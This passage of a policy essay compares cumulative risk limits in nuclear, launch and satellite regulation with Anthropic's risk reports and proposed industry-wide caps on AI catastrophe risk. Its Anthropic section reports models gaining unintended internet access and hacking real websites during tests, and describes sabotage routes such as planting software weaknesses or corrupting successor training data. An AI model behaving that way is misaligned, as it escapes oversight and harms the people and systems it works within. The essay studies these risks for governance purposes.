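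The constraint is a planning tool, and exceeding it, unlike exceeding the dose limit, doesn't automatically break the law. An operator that exceeds it has to look for ways to reduce the dose. Even when the dose is below the constraint, the operator should look for ways to reduce it further at reasonable cost, so it can't treat 0.3 millisieverts as an allowance to use up.

A worker's radiation doses count toward a single limit, even if she changes employers. The ICRP recommends limiting the dose to an average of 20 millisieverts a year over five years, with no more than 50 in any one year. A contractor who receives 45 in the first year can receive only 55 over the next four, even at another plant. Personal monitors measure the dose, and many countries keep records that follow workers between employers. These records would also stop employers from splitting a risky job into short contracts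 to avoid the limit.

Adding doses makes sense under the ICRP's assumption that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, with no safe level. Scientists have long disputed this assumption at low doses, and the 2025 presidential order told the NRC to reconsider relying on it. Even if the assumption were wrong and radiation did no harm below some threshold, a limit on the total would still be useful, because several sources that were each harmless alone could together take a person above the threshold.

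### Launches: one limit for three hazards

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial rocket launches and measures their risk in expected casualties, the average number of people outside the operation whom a launch would seriously injure or kill. It used to limit each of three hazards to 30 expected casualties per million launches, but replaced those limits with a combined limit of 100 per million (1 in 10,000).

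Under the earlier rule, a launch with a risk of 50 in a million from debris and none from the other hazards failed, while a launch with 30 in a million from each of the three hazards passed, although its total was 90. Both pass under the combined limit. The new rule didn't make launches safer, because any launch that met the three old limits also meets the new one. Its advantage is that it limits the public's combined risk from a launch. It also lets an operator focus on whichever hazard is cheapest to reduce.

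The FAA adds up the risks from different hazards within a launch, but not the risks from different launches. One licence can cover many launches, each of which must meet the same criteria, and the number of launches doesn't affect the safety review. By 2035, replacing satellites in the large networks companies have proposed could take about 119 launches a year. If each launch just met the per-launch limit, together they would cause about 0.012 expected casualties a year, or about one every 84 years. Satellites falling back to Earth could add much more.

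### Re-entry: thousands of satellites that each pass

Companies are placing thousands of communications satellites in low orbits, where each lasts a few years before it falls into the atmosphere and mostly burns up. Since 2001, US government guidelines have recommended that the risk of a casualty from a re-entering object stay below 1 in 10,000. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, applies the same figure to each spacecraft.

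Congress asked the FAA to examine the danger from large groups of satellites, or constellations. The FAA's *Risk Associated with Reentry Disposal of Satellites from Proposed Large Constellations* (2023) uses an analysis by the Aerospace Corporation, a government-funded non-profit research organisation. The analysts assumed that 12 proposed constellations would be complete by 2035, with 54,902 satellites in orbit and about 9,800 falling back each year. They estimated that 28,000 hazardous fragments would reach the ground each year, causing 0.6 expected casualties, compared with an estimated 0.07 from all re-entering objects in 2021.

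Dividing each constellation's yearly figure by its number of re-entries gives the risk per satellite.

| Proposed constellation | Re-entries per year | Expected casualties per satellite | Below 100 in a million? | Expected casualties per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, second-generation Starlink | 6,000 | 65 in a million | Yes | 0.39 |
| OneWeb | 709 | 30 in a million | Yes | 0.021 |
| Amazon Kuiper | 462 | 35 in a million | Yes | 0.016 |
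| Boeing | 13 | 300 in a million | No | 0.0039 |

On these estimates, a per-satellite limit would stop Boeing's constellation and allow SpaceX's, though SpaceX's would cause 100 times as many casualties. Boeing's satellites would exceed the limit because they are about five times as heavy as SpaceX's, and the analysts assumed that heavier satellites leave more surviving debris. For all 12 constellations together to meet a limit of 1 in 10,000 per year, the average risk per satellite would have to fall to about 1 in 98 million.

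At one point the FAA describes its 2035 estimate, an average of 0.61 casualties a year, as a 61% chance of a death. The chance of at least one casualty in a year would be lower, because some years would have two or more. If the casualties were independent, the formula for a constant hazard rate would give about 46%.

No American agency limits the total risk from a satellite constellation. The FCC assesses each spacecraft separately. When it asked for comments on a limit for whole constellations, companies that ran or might run large ones generally preferred to keep the individual test, while other commenters generally preferred a cumulative one. The FAA could write its own rule, but it says it wouldn't do so if the FCC did. The FAA also has no authority over foreign launches, so if a company launched half its satellites abroad, the agency would review only half the total risk.

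A yearly limit also raises practical questions, several of which the FAA lists. Regulators could give out the permitted risk in the order that companies applied, divide it equally among that year's applicants, or average it over several years. As with a yearly limit on AI risk, they would also have to choose whether to count a satellite in the year it launches or the year it does harm, which is hard to predict.

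### SpaceX's objection

SpaceX accounts for more than 85% of the estimated risk, and it rejected the analysis within days of its publication. SpaceNews reported in October 2023 that the company told the FAA and Congress its satellites burn up completely. The estimate of surviving debris came from an old NASA study of Iridium's satellites, which weren't designed to burn up. SpaceX also complained that the Aerospace Corporation never asked to see SpaceX's engineering analysis, and that the total included thousands of satellites no longer in companies' plans.

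The FAA had already acknowledged that the rise in risk is minimal if no debris from Starlink satellites survives reentry. Without SpaceX's three constellations, the estimate for 2035 falls from 0.61 to about 0.08 casualties a year. Multiplying a per-satellite risk estimate by thousands also multiplies any error in it, so a regulator that adds up risks needs better estimates than one that only checks whether each satellite's risk is below a limit.

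Past re-entries don't settle the dispute. By the time of SpaceX's letter, 358 Starlink satellites had fallen, and nobody had reported debris on the ground. But even if the Aerospace Corporation were right, the expected number of casualties from those re-entries would have been only about 0.02, so a record without injuries was very likely either way. Most of the debris would also have landed in the sea or far from people. The Aerospace Corporation's own estimates vary too. Its paper *Large Constellation Disposal Hazards* estimates up to one casualty every ten years, about a sixth of the rate in the FAA's report. KTVZ reported that after SpaceX complained, the Aerospace Corporation said it was reviewing and updating its data.

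Some people might accept the higher estimate because the risk is spread over the whole world. In 2021, the chance that falling debris would injure or kill any particular person was below one in 10 billion, and the FAA considers individual risk a better measure than total risk for such rare accidents.

This reply is much weaker for an AI catastrophe that could kill many people at once. In the earlier worked example, the industry's models carried a 0.225% risk of catastrophe per year. If the catastrophe killed 1% of the world's population, each person's risk of death would average about 1 in 44,000 a year, more than 20 times the one in a million that UK nuclear regulators call broadly acceptable. If it killed only 50 people, the risk to any one person would be negligible, so the argument depends on the catastrophe's severity.

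### What these methods need, and what AI lacks

All three regimes depend on estimates that someone can check, for instance against failure records for pumps and valves or readings from workers' radiation monitors. Where the data are poor, as with satellite debris that survives reentry, the total is disputed. Frontier AI has no comparable record for its most severe harms.

Without a credible total, an AI company could use only the lowest band of the nuclear method, which permits increases below one-hundredth of the plant's limit. If the company's limit were 0.01% a year, an update would have to add less than 0.0001%. Nobody can currently measure such a small increase in the risk of an AI catastrophe. AI companies could at least copy the NRC's requirement to monitor changes after approving them. They could count how often users get past a model's safeguards and compare that with the rate they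 assumed before release.

The methods also need an operator who is responsible for the total. A nuclear plant has one licence holder, and the regulator can tell it to fix a pump or shut down the reactor. An AI company has similar control over a model until it publishes the weights, but no single company is responsible when an attacker combines models from several developers.

Finally, a regulator has to know the total and be able to act on it. The NRC can see a plant's total risk, although its figures per reactor can hide the risk of a whole site. The FAA and the FCC each see part of the risk from satellites. Neither the EU's code of practice nor SB 53 requires a total, so AI regulators have none to compare with a limit.

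The NRC keeps the lines between its bands approximate because its own reviewers can weigh the uncertainty in each case. It is stricter where operators approve changes themselves. An operator that exceeds the figures can't treat them as met, but may submit the change for review instead. AI companies mostly approve their own releases. Koessler and colleagues want risk limits to inform release decisions without determining them, but under the NRC's approach a company would have that flexibility only if an outside reviewer made the final decision.

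## Risk reports that cover a whole company

AI companies mostly assess their models one at a time, but Anthropic has also begun to publish risk reports that cover the whole company. The first came out in February 2026 and the second in August.

### From system cards to company reports

A system card describes one new model's abilities and its behaviour in tests. By contrast, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) is "not scoped to a single AI model". Anthropic presents it as an assessment of all its activities, including models that only its own staff use. The report also covers the company's safeguards and security, and gives Anthropic's opinion of the level of risk for each type of catastrophe.

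Internal use matters because Anthropic expects a substantial fraction of the risk of sabotage by AI to come from models working on the company's own code, training data and safety research. Two of the eight routes to catastrophe Anthropic considers involve more than one model. A model could plant a weakness in the company's software for a later model to exploit, or corrupt the data that will train its successor. A reviewer who looked only at the successor would have little reason to check what the earlier model had written.

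Anthropic developed its company-wide risk report in steps. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that the company's deployed models would act against human intentions, and judged it very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic then promised a sabotage report for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and published one for Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026. Later that month, it reused nearly the same text as the sabotage section of its first company-wide report, so a large part of that report was also an assessment of one model.

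### Marginal and "absolute" risk

One of the two measures Anthropic gives for each risk is marginal risk, which is what all its systems together add to the risk from other developers' systems. The baseline excludes Anthropic's own systems, so the company's small increases can't become part of it.

The second measure, which Anthropic calls "absolute" risk, is the risk the whole industry would impose if every developer had models and practices similar to Anthropic's. This figure is hypothetical, though its name suggests a measured total. If Anthropic's own risk were 0.01% a year and the industry had five developers with independent risks, the hypothetical risk would be about 0.05% a year. If two of the five had much weaker safeguards and a risk of 0.1% each, the real total would be about 0.23%. If the other developers were more careful than Anthropic, the hypothetical figure would be too high.

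The hypothetical figure is still useful because Anthropic can estimate it largely from its own records, without knowing its competitors' secrets, and a careless competitor doesn't make Anthropic's safeguards look better. It also helps show whether the company's practices would be acceptable if everyone adopted them. A government that wanted to know how much risk the whole industry is creating would need a different figure.

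In February, Anthropic rated the sabotage risk from its own models and from the industry as a whole as "very low but not negligible". If there were ten similar developers and their risks added up, the industry's risk would be ten times one company's. So either the rating covers a tenfold range, or Anthropic thinks the companies' risks largely overlap.

### The ratings in February and August 2026

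Both reports cover four threats. The first is sabotage, in which a model uses its wide access inside an organisation to tamper with that organisation's systems or decisions. The August report calls this misalignment in high-stakes settings. The second is automated research, which could upset the balance of power within or between nations if AI sped up technical progress enough. The third and fourth are chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic divides into known types, which small groups might obtain with a model's help, and novel types, which better-resourced groups might create and which could do far more damage than COVID-19.

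| Threat | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage or misalignment | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research | Very low | Low, with less confidence than before |
| Known types of weapon | Very low but not negligible | Raised, but no higher than low |
| Novel weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | No reported rise |

In April, Anthropic published an update on a single model and rated its misalignment risk "very low, but higher than" for earlier models. By August the rating had risen to low. In the later system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after it learned how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during testing and hacked real websites in three cases, and that Anthropic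 noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

According to thezvi, the company's chain of argument still led to "very low", but the company reported "low" to allow for errors in the argument. This adjustment is mathematically sound as well as cautious. An assessor might be 90% sure that a risk is 0.001% but think there is a 10% chance that the argument is wrong and the risk is 0.1%. The overall probability is then about 0.011%, or 11 times the argument's figure.

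The rating for known types of weapon rose because Anthropic found a mistake. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company had left its bioweapon filters off for exchanges with contractors for eleven months. Nearly all the exchanges were presumably harmless. But the February rating relied partly on filters of this kind, and Anthropic didn't know then that so much traffic bypassed them. It therefore revised the old rating as well as issuing a new one. Earlier entries in a running total also need to be revised when a mistake is found, because an uncorrected error carries into every later total. A company report is a better place than a system card for this kind of correction, since one failed filter can affect every model that relies on it.

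What happened to the rating for automated research is less clear. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes it as staying at low, and counts only two rises among the four threats. Anthropic's table from February lists it as "very low", so the rating seems to have risen, perhaps in an update between the two reports. According to a news article reposted by the trading site Webull, confidence fell because Anthropic's most concrete tests in this area have begun to saturate, so better models no longer score noticeably higher on them.

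Anthropic's second *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also has a section on unreleased models. It bases much of its case about misalignment on Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company doesn't intend to release Model 2, so it would never count toward a per-release limit.

Model 2 is only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on a general index of ability, which thezvi equates to about a month of progress, though he suspects that this understates the gap. Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Its main advantage is therefore in the internal work where Anthropic expects much of the sabotage risk to arise.

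The August report, published on the 14th, covers events only up to 15 July, so it leaves out Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released later in July. A reader who wants a company-wide view has to combine the report with that model's system card.

### Adding across routes, models and threats

A company could add up its risk across the different routes to one kind of catastrophe, across its models, or across all the kinds of catastrophe it considers. Anthropic's reports include parts of each sum, but mostly in words rather than numbers.

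For sabotage, the February report argues against each of the eight routes, and Anthropic thinks that a strong case against each gives reasonably high assurance overall. But small risks add up, and at 0.002% each, the eight could total as much as 0.016%. All eight arguments also rely partly on evidence that Opus 4.6 doesn't tend to pursue harmful goals, and Anthropic considers monitoring only a weak safeguard against three of the routes. If the evidence about the model's goals were wrong, all eight routes would become more likely.

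This later became a practical concern. After investigating the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no legitimate solution, but says the most worrying behaviour is still hard to find before release.

The August report comes closer to a true sum. As thezvi describes it, Anthropic defines misalignment risk as the total expected harm that its safeguards fail to prevent. It divides the risk it has modelled into misalignment it already knows about, unknown misalignment that would appear in many situations, and unknown misalignment confined to particular situations. Each part is a product:

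risk = probability that it occurs × harm if it occurs × fraction of the harm that safeguards don't prevent

If known misalignment had a 50% chance of occurring, would do a tenth of a catastrophe's harm, and got past the safeguards 0.1% of the time, it would contribute 0.005% of a catastrophe to the total expected harm. An assessor could then add the other two parts. But Anthropic mostly describes the factors as "low" or "very low" instead of giving numbers. Thezvi accepts that the formula is true by definition, but says he doesn't know how anyone would calculate the total.

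Anthropic discusses most of its models only briefly. In February it wrote that its other models posed "similar or less risk" than Opus 4.6, because they were less capable, did similar work, or had fewer opportunities to do harm. It separately tested the two models that least fitted this description. One was a version trained to refuse fewer requests, which the company uses mainly for safety testing. The other was Claude Gov, a variant of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for classified government work. Claude Gov cooperated significantly more often with requests that would normally count as misuse, sometimes beyond what Anthropic had intended, but the company didn't consider this highly relevant to sabotage.

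If nine other models each pose similar or less risk, the company's total is between one and ten times the risk from the featured model. For sabotage, the lower end is plausible, because Opus 4.6 did most of the internal work and weaker models could hardly carry out a complex plan. For weapons, a second model may add some risk of its own. Anthropic's weapons analysis covered Opus 4.6, which has the company's stronger protections, together with the less capable Claude Sonnet 4, which has weaker ones. An attacker blocked by the filters on Opus 4.6 can still try Sonnet 4.

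The February executive summary rates each threat in words and gives no combined probability. In it, Anthropic concludes that the risk from each threat is low, and that continuing to develop and release models passes "a societal cost-benefit test" because it keeps the company in a position to do beneficial things. However, Anthropic says on its policy page that the reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models".

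Adding up the risks from the four threats would take some care even if each had a numerical estimate. Sabotage causes harm by making other catastrophes more likely, and Anthropic gives priority to forms that would raise their likelihood by 50% or more. If the other catastrophes had a combined probability of 2% over several decades, and there were a 1% chance this year of sabotage that raised that probability by half, the sabotage would add 0.01 percentage points to the total risk. But the resulting catastrophe might come years later, or through another company's model, and so fall outside Anthropic's figure for the year.

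### Checking the ratings against a yearly limit

To compare Anthropic's ratings with a limit on its company-year risk, a reader would have to guess what probabilities the words stand for. If the limit were 0.01% a year, "very low" meant 0.002% and "low" meant 0.005%, February's ratings of three very low and one low would add up to 0.011%, just above the limit, although each threat alone would be well below it. August's four ratings, which all seem to have been low, would add up to 0.02%, twice the limit. If the words meant a tenth of these figures, the company would be well under the limit both times.

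The February summary also doesn't state what period the ratings cover. They could refer to harm over the next year or to all the harm the current models will ever cause. In the second case, adding the February and August figures wouldn't give a yearly total, because the sum would count many models twice.

Anthropic's definition of "catastrophic" is another obstacle. It covers harms such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and Anthropic says it isn't adopting any legal definition. SB 53's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries is far lower. The risk of harm on Anthropic's scale could be "very low" while the risk of an event that meets SB 53's threshold is much higher, so we can't tell from the ratings whether Anthropic would meet a limit on the catastrophes the state law describes. The four threats also exclude cyberattacks by people who misuse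 the models, which thezvi finds odd because he thinks the company has to deal with them in practice.

A reader can learn more about the direction of change. In Anthropic's own opinion, its risk rose between February and August, which single-model reports might not have shown. But a risk could double and still be described only as "very low" unless Anthropic added a qualifier, as it did in April.

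### Outside reviews

METR, a research organisation that tests what frontier models can do, reviewed the February section on automated research and had access to some unpublished material. METR found that the section didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey about how people used the model, which METR considered weak because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, the framing was poor, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic also counted one missing answer as a "no". Its argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research well before automating all of it.

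METR nevertheless agreed with the rating, because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't do the research in question and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated an important field. With only the evidence in Anthropic's report, METR would probably have disagreed. That gap in the report's evidence would matter if a limit depended on the rating. METR could rely on evidence that accumulated after Opus 4.6 was released, but a company that must decide before a release has only the argument available at the time.

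METR also published an updated review because it expected Anthropic to revise the section. So outside reviewers can improve a report, though this review covered only one of the four threats.

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, writing for GovAI, at first viewed Anthropic's 2026 policy rather negatively because it dropped the promise to pause. They became more positive partly because of the risk reports, which cover internal models and explain why the company went ahead. Their main reservation is that Anthropic judges itself. At the time, the policy required an independent review only if a model was "highly capable", which they describe as a very high bar, and Anthropic had significantly redacted the report. Anthropic argued that broader review wasn't yet feasible because no well-established organisations existed to do it. Williams and Freund reply that the company could help create such organisations,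 for instance by committing to work with them.

Anthropic partly met this objection in April, when it authorised the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside reviews. The Trust did not request one for the August report, and thezvi advises it to do so next time. The report does include a review of its misalignment assessment by Claude, Anthropic's own model. According to thezvi, Claude raised the concern that Anthropic's training might have made its alignment tests less reliable. That concern is reasonable, but Claude is hardly an independent reviewer of a report on how far people can trust models like it.

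Williams and Freund also doubt that a bad finding would have much effect. If Anthropic reported that the risk was unacceptably high and released its models anyway, they expect the public would react less strongly than if it had broken a promise to pause. Like an environmental impact statement, a risk report requires the company to disclose a danger but does not require it to keep that danger below a limit.

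### Later statements and other developers

Anthropic's reports are due at most six months apart, so its third is due by the middle of February 2027. It appears not to have come out by late October 2026. That month, the company made another public statement about its overall risks when it applied to sell shares on the stock market. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* describes more than 90 pages of risk factors, including the possibility that AI systems pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also told investors that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026).

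The filing doesn't contradict the August ratings, since a catastrophe can be possible but unlikely. It also mentions cyberattacks, which the risk reports don't treat as a separate threat. A company writes such a filing to warn investors about what could go wrong, and a list of dangers without probabilities is even harder to compare with a limit than a rating in words is.

Early in 2026, Williams and Freund knew of no other frontier company that published anything like Anthropic's risk reports in a structured way. Much of this information should also appear in the quarterly summaries that SB 53 requires and in the reports that developers prepare under the EU's code of practice. Companies send these to regulators, so officials may eventually be able to compare several developers while the public can read only Anthropic's assessment. Officials would still lack a common scale, because one company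 may call a risk "low" that another would call "very low".

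## Limits on the risk from the whole industry

If regulators allowed each company at most a 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, 50 companies with independent risks could together create about a 0.5% chance a year. A limit on each company doesn't cap the total when anyone can start a company, and a firm can become a developer cheaply by further training a model whose weights are published. A careless newcomer could also raise the risk from other companies, because some of the policies that Williams and colleagues reviewed let a company weaken its safeguards in response to a competitor's weaker ones.

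A cap on the industry's total risk would apply no matter how many companies there were. It would require an estimate of every developer's risk, a rule for dividing the permitted total among them, and someone who tracks the total and can refuse a release that would push it over the cap. Nuclear regulators do something close to this for a single plant, but nobody does it for AI.

The first gap is in numerical estimates, since company policies and risk reports mostly describe risk in words. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a comparison of AI companies' safety practices, notes that even the fuller company frameworks sometimes lack truly independent audits. Nobody has offered to keep a total of the industry's risk either. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI has proposed a federal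 regime whose evaluator couldn't block a deployment, while Anthropic has proposed one that would let the government block or reverse deployments that fail its tests. Anthropic's version is much stronger, but if officials judge each deployment on its own tests, they could approve the fiftieth without knowing the combined risk of the first 49.

### A monthly cap for each company

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026, includes a regime that supplies most of the missing parts. The US government would require AI companies to give several outside assessors the same access as employees. Each assessor would estimate the chance that a company's operations lead to an irreversible AI takeover over a coming period. The government would then average the estimates, using the same weights for every company, and compare the result with a limit such as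 1% a month.

The 1% comes from an invented example. At full speed, the takeoff (the period of rapid progress in the earlier conversion example) lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of takeover. In an alternative future with the regime in place, the chance is about 40%. That corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.51. Divided equally among three companies, this is 0.17 each, or about 1% a month for 17 months. The project expects less risk early in the takeoff than late, so the limit would have to exceed 1% in the later months.

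The regime starts from a total risk for the industry, but the government enforces only each company's monthly risk limit. If the number of companies or the length of the takeoff changes, the same 1% limit allows a very different total risk.

| Companies, each at 1% a month | Length of takeoff | Chance of takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 months | 42% |
| 3 | 30 months | 60% |
| 6 | 18 months | 66% |
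| 6 | 30 months | 84% |

The second row matters most, because the project thinks that slowing down in the US alone could gain about a year. With three companies, the government would have to lower each company's limit to about 0.57% a month to keep the total risk at 40% over 30 months, and it would have to recalculate whenever another company entered.

Averaging gives the assessor with the highest estimate the most influence. If three assessors with equal weights put a company's monthly risk at 0.2%, 0.5% and 4%, the average is about 1.6% and the company fails, though two of the three think it is well within the limit. This bias is sensible when one mistake could be irreversible, but it gives companies a strong reason to get the third assessor replaced. The assessors must also agree on what counts as a takeover. The project's examples include early signs, such as a chief executive who can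 no longer switch off the company's own data centre, and late ones, such as a billion deaths. Early signs give governments time to act but are harder to define.

The AI Futures Project considers a well-run version of this regime ideal but would introduce it last. It would start with simpler rules that auditors can check more easily, such as a temporary pause or a minimum share of computing power for customers and safety research. It expects companies to press assessors for low estimates, and it warns that a government could punish a company it disliked through a system that depends on judgement. An assessment of one short period may also leave out harm that comes later, for instance after a rival steals a model.

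Commenters on the AI Futures Project post add that no federal statute authorises such a regime, and that companies now give assessors access voluntarily, so a company could withdraw it just when the findings became damaging. One commenter points to banking, where examiners have a legal right of entry. A cap would have to give assessors the same right, because a running total of risk is useless if the riskiest company can opt out.

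### Why companies race

A company that slows down bears the losses alone but shares the benefit with everyone. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan quantifies this with a model of three labs, using starting figures from the AI Futures Project. In the model, each lab's AI models contribute a third of the industry's cumulative hazard, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three stand to gain.

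Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making models more capable, and labs that finish the takeoff sooner are more likely to win a commercial prize. Suppose the industry has three labs that each spend half their computing power this way. If one lab slowed down by a month, the industry's cumulative hazard would fall by about 0.028, which would raise that lab's expected payoff by about 2.8%. But the lab would lose 0.25% because its profits came later and about 2.5% because its rivals became more likely to win, so it would gain nothing by slowing. If all three slowed by a month together, the hazard would fall by 0.083 and no lab's chance of winning would change. Each lab's expected payoff would then rise by about 8% from the lower hazard and fall by 0.25% from the later profits.

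| Case | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Common rule for three labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

In the first three rows, Gan assumes that the number of labs doesn't change the industry's hazard at a given speed, so all of the increase comes from labs racing harder. If each new lab instead adds its own fixed hazard, labs don't always race harder, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one lab to five.

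One lab's restraint reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. If one of the three labs cuts its capability research almost to zero, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That reduction is about a quarter of what the same cut would achieve if it bound all three. Voluntary restraint has also been weakening. The Axios article *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause.

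Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026. They promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee, but accepted no limit on speed. In the model, if the accord led every lab to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the labs would race harder and the risk would fall only to 54%. Adding a common rule on speed would reduce it to 4%.

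Gan stresses that the inputs are illustrative and that the results don't estimate any real lab's risk. The model also can't confirm that the AI Futures Project's regime would bring the risk down to 40%, because Gan used the 40% to set how productive safety research is. Gan chose the strength of competition so that three racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability, but no strength produces that split if the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months. The finding that a common rule lowers the risk depends less on the inputs. With a full-speed risk of 25% instead of 75%, such a rule still lowers the risk to about 4%. But Gan's rule limits research, so the finding supports binding every company more than it supports a limit on estimated risk in particular.

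A limit on risk would let each company decide how to meet it, and customers might be worse off as a result. In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan considers a lab that moves computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early in the takeoff. In the same illustrative scenario, customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during that period, and the risk falls from 75% to 51%.

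### Adding unlike risks

An industry total also has to combine different kinds of risk, which companies don't yet do for a single system. Ziosi and colleagues found that criteria for accepting a system's combined risk are "often absent or left implicit". Other fields sometimes use a weighted sum, but weights for theft, an epidemic and the loss of people's rights are hard to choose. It is also unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole system unacceptable. A cap on the probability of catastrophe avoids part of this difficulty, because any event above the chosen severity counts once, whatever its cause.

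CENTRY, the monitoring software that Banerjee and Raju propose, divides a total risk budget among a system's data, hardware and models. Each must stay within its own budget, which is stricter than keeping the sum within the total. If the budgets are 4, 2 and 4 and the risks are 5, 0 and 2, the system fails because its data exceed their budget, even though its total risk of 7 is below the limit of 10. The same rule for companies would forbid them to trade allowances. This would make it easy to tell which company was responsible for a breach, but would waste any allowance the safer companies left unused.

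The software infers the risk from the system's behaviour because it can't observe the risk directly, so the guarantee of staying within the risk budget depends on accurate calibration and effective ways to intervene.

Overlap between companies' risks would make the division harder. Suppose two companies each carry 10 units of risk, of which 6 come from the same attackers, who would use either company's model. The total is 14, because the shared 6 units count only once, and a regulator might assign 7 to each company. If one company closed, the attackers would all move to the other, and its assigned risk would rise from 7 to 10. It could then exceed its share even though it had changed nothing.

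### Five companies and a latecomer

For example, a government could cap the industry's risk at 0.1% a year and divide it into 100 units, each a one-in-100,000 chance of catastrophe. If five companies wanted to release models that needed 120 units altogether, the government could give each company an equal share, divide the units in proportion to computing power, auction them, or serve companies in the order they apply.

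| Company | Units needed | Equal shares | By computing power | Auction | First come, first served |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 20 | 40 | 45 | 45 |
| B | 30 | 20 | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| C | 20 | 20 | 15 | 15 | 20 |
| D | 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| E | 15 | 20 | 5 | 0 | 15 |

In July a sixth company, F, arrives with a useful model that needs 10 units, and the government has none left.

Equal shares are simple, but D and E receive 15 units they don't need while A and B get less than they need. A firm can also get two shares by splitting into two companies. F gets no share until January, when everyone's share falls to 16.7 units. C, which has been using all 20 of its units, must then make its models safer or withdraw one.

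Dividing the units by computing power matches the companies' needs more closely in this case, but it favours large companies. If A doubled its computing power, its share would rise from 40 units to 57 and everyone else's would fall by 29%, even though no model had become safer. F, with 2% of the industry's computing power, would get 2 units the next year. If the government divided the units by use instead, a company could increase its share by giving its product away.

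In the auction, B offers $12 million a unit, D $10 million, A $8 million, C $5 million and E $3 million. Every winner pays the lowest successful bid, $5 million a unit, so a company that makes its models 10 units safer saves $50 million a year. Equal shares create this incentive only for companies at their limit. However, because bids reflect profit, richer companies can outbid others whose models may be worth more to the public.

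The auction also gives F a way to enter the market. F would pay up to $9 million a unit, so C could withdraw a model and sell F 10 units at a price that suits both. But if F's entry would cost A $120 million in profits, A would do better to buy those 10 units and leave them unused, because F would pay at most $90 million for them. Hoarding would be more expensive if units expired at the end of the year and companies lost any they didn't use.

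First come, first served creates the worst incentives. In the last column, the companies apply in the order E, A, C, B, D, and D gets nothing although it needs the least. The next year, every company will apply on the first day, with unfinished models and inflated requests.

All four rules reward a company for underestimating its risk, since a model assessed at 10 units uses half the allowance of one assessed at 20. If the government based the first shares on past risk, companies would want high estimates in the reference year and low ones afterwards, and the most dangerous company would receive the largest share. Outside assessors are therefore necessary under any of them. The assessors could check their estimates against the number of breached safeguards and charge a company extra units when its estimate proves too low.

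With honest estimates, an auction of units that expire each year looks best to me of the four
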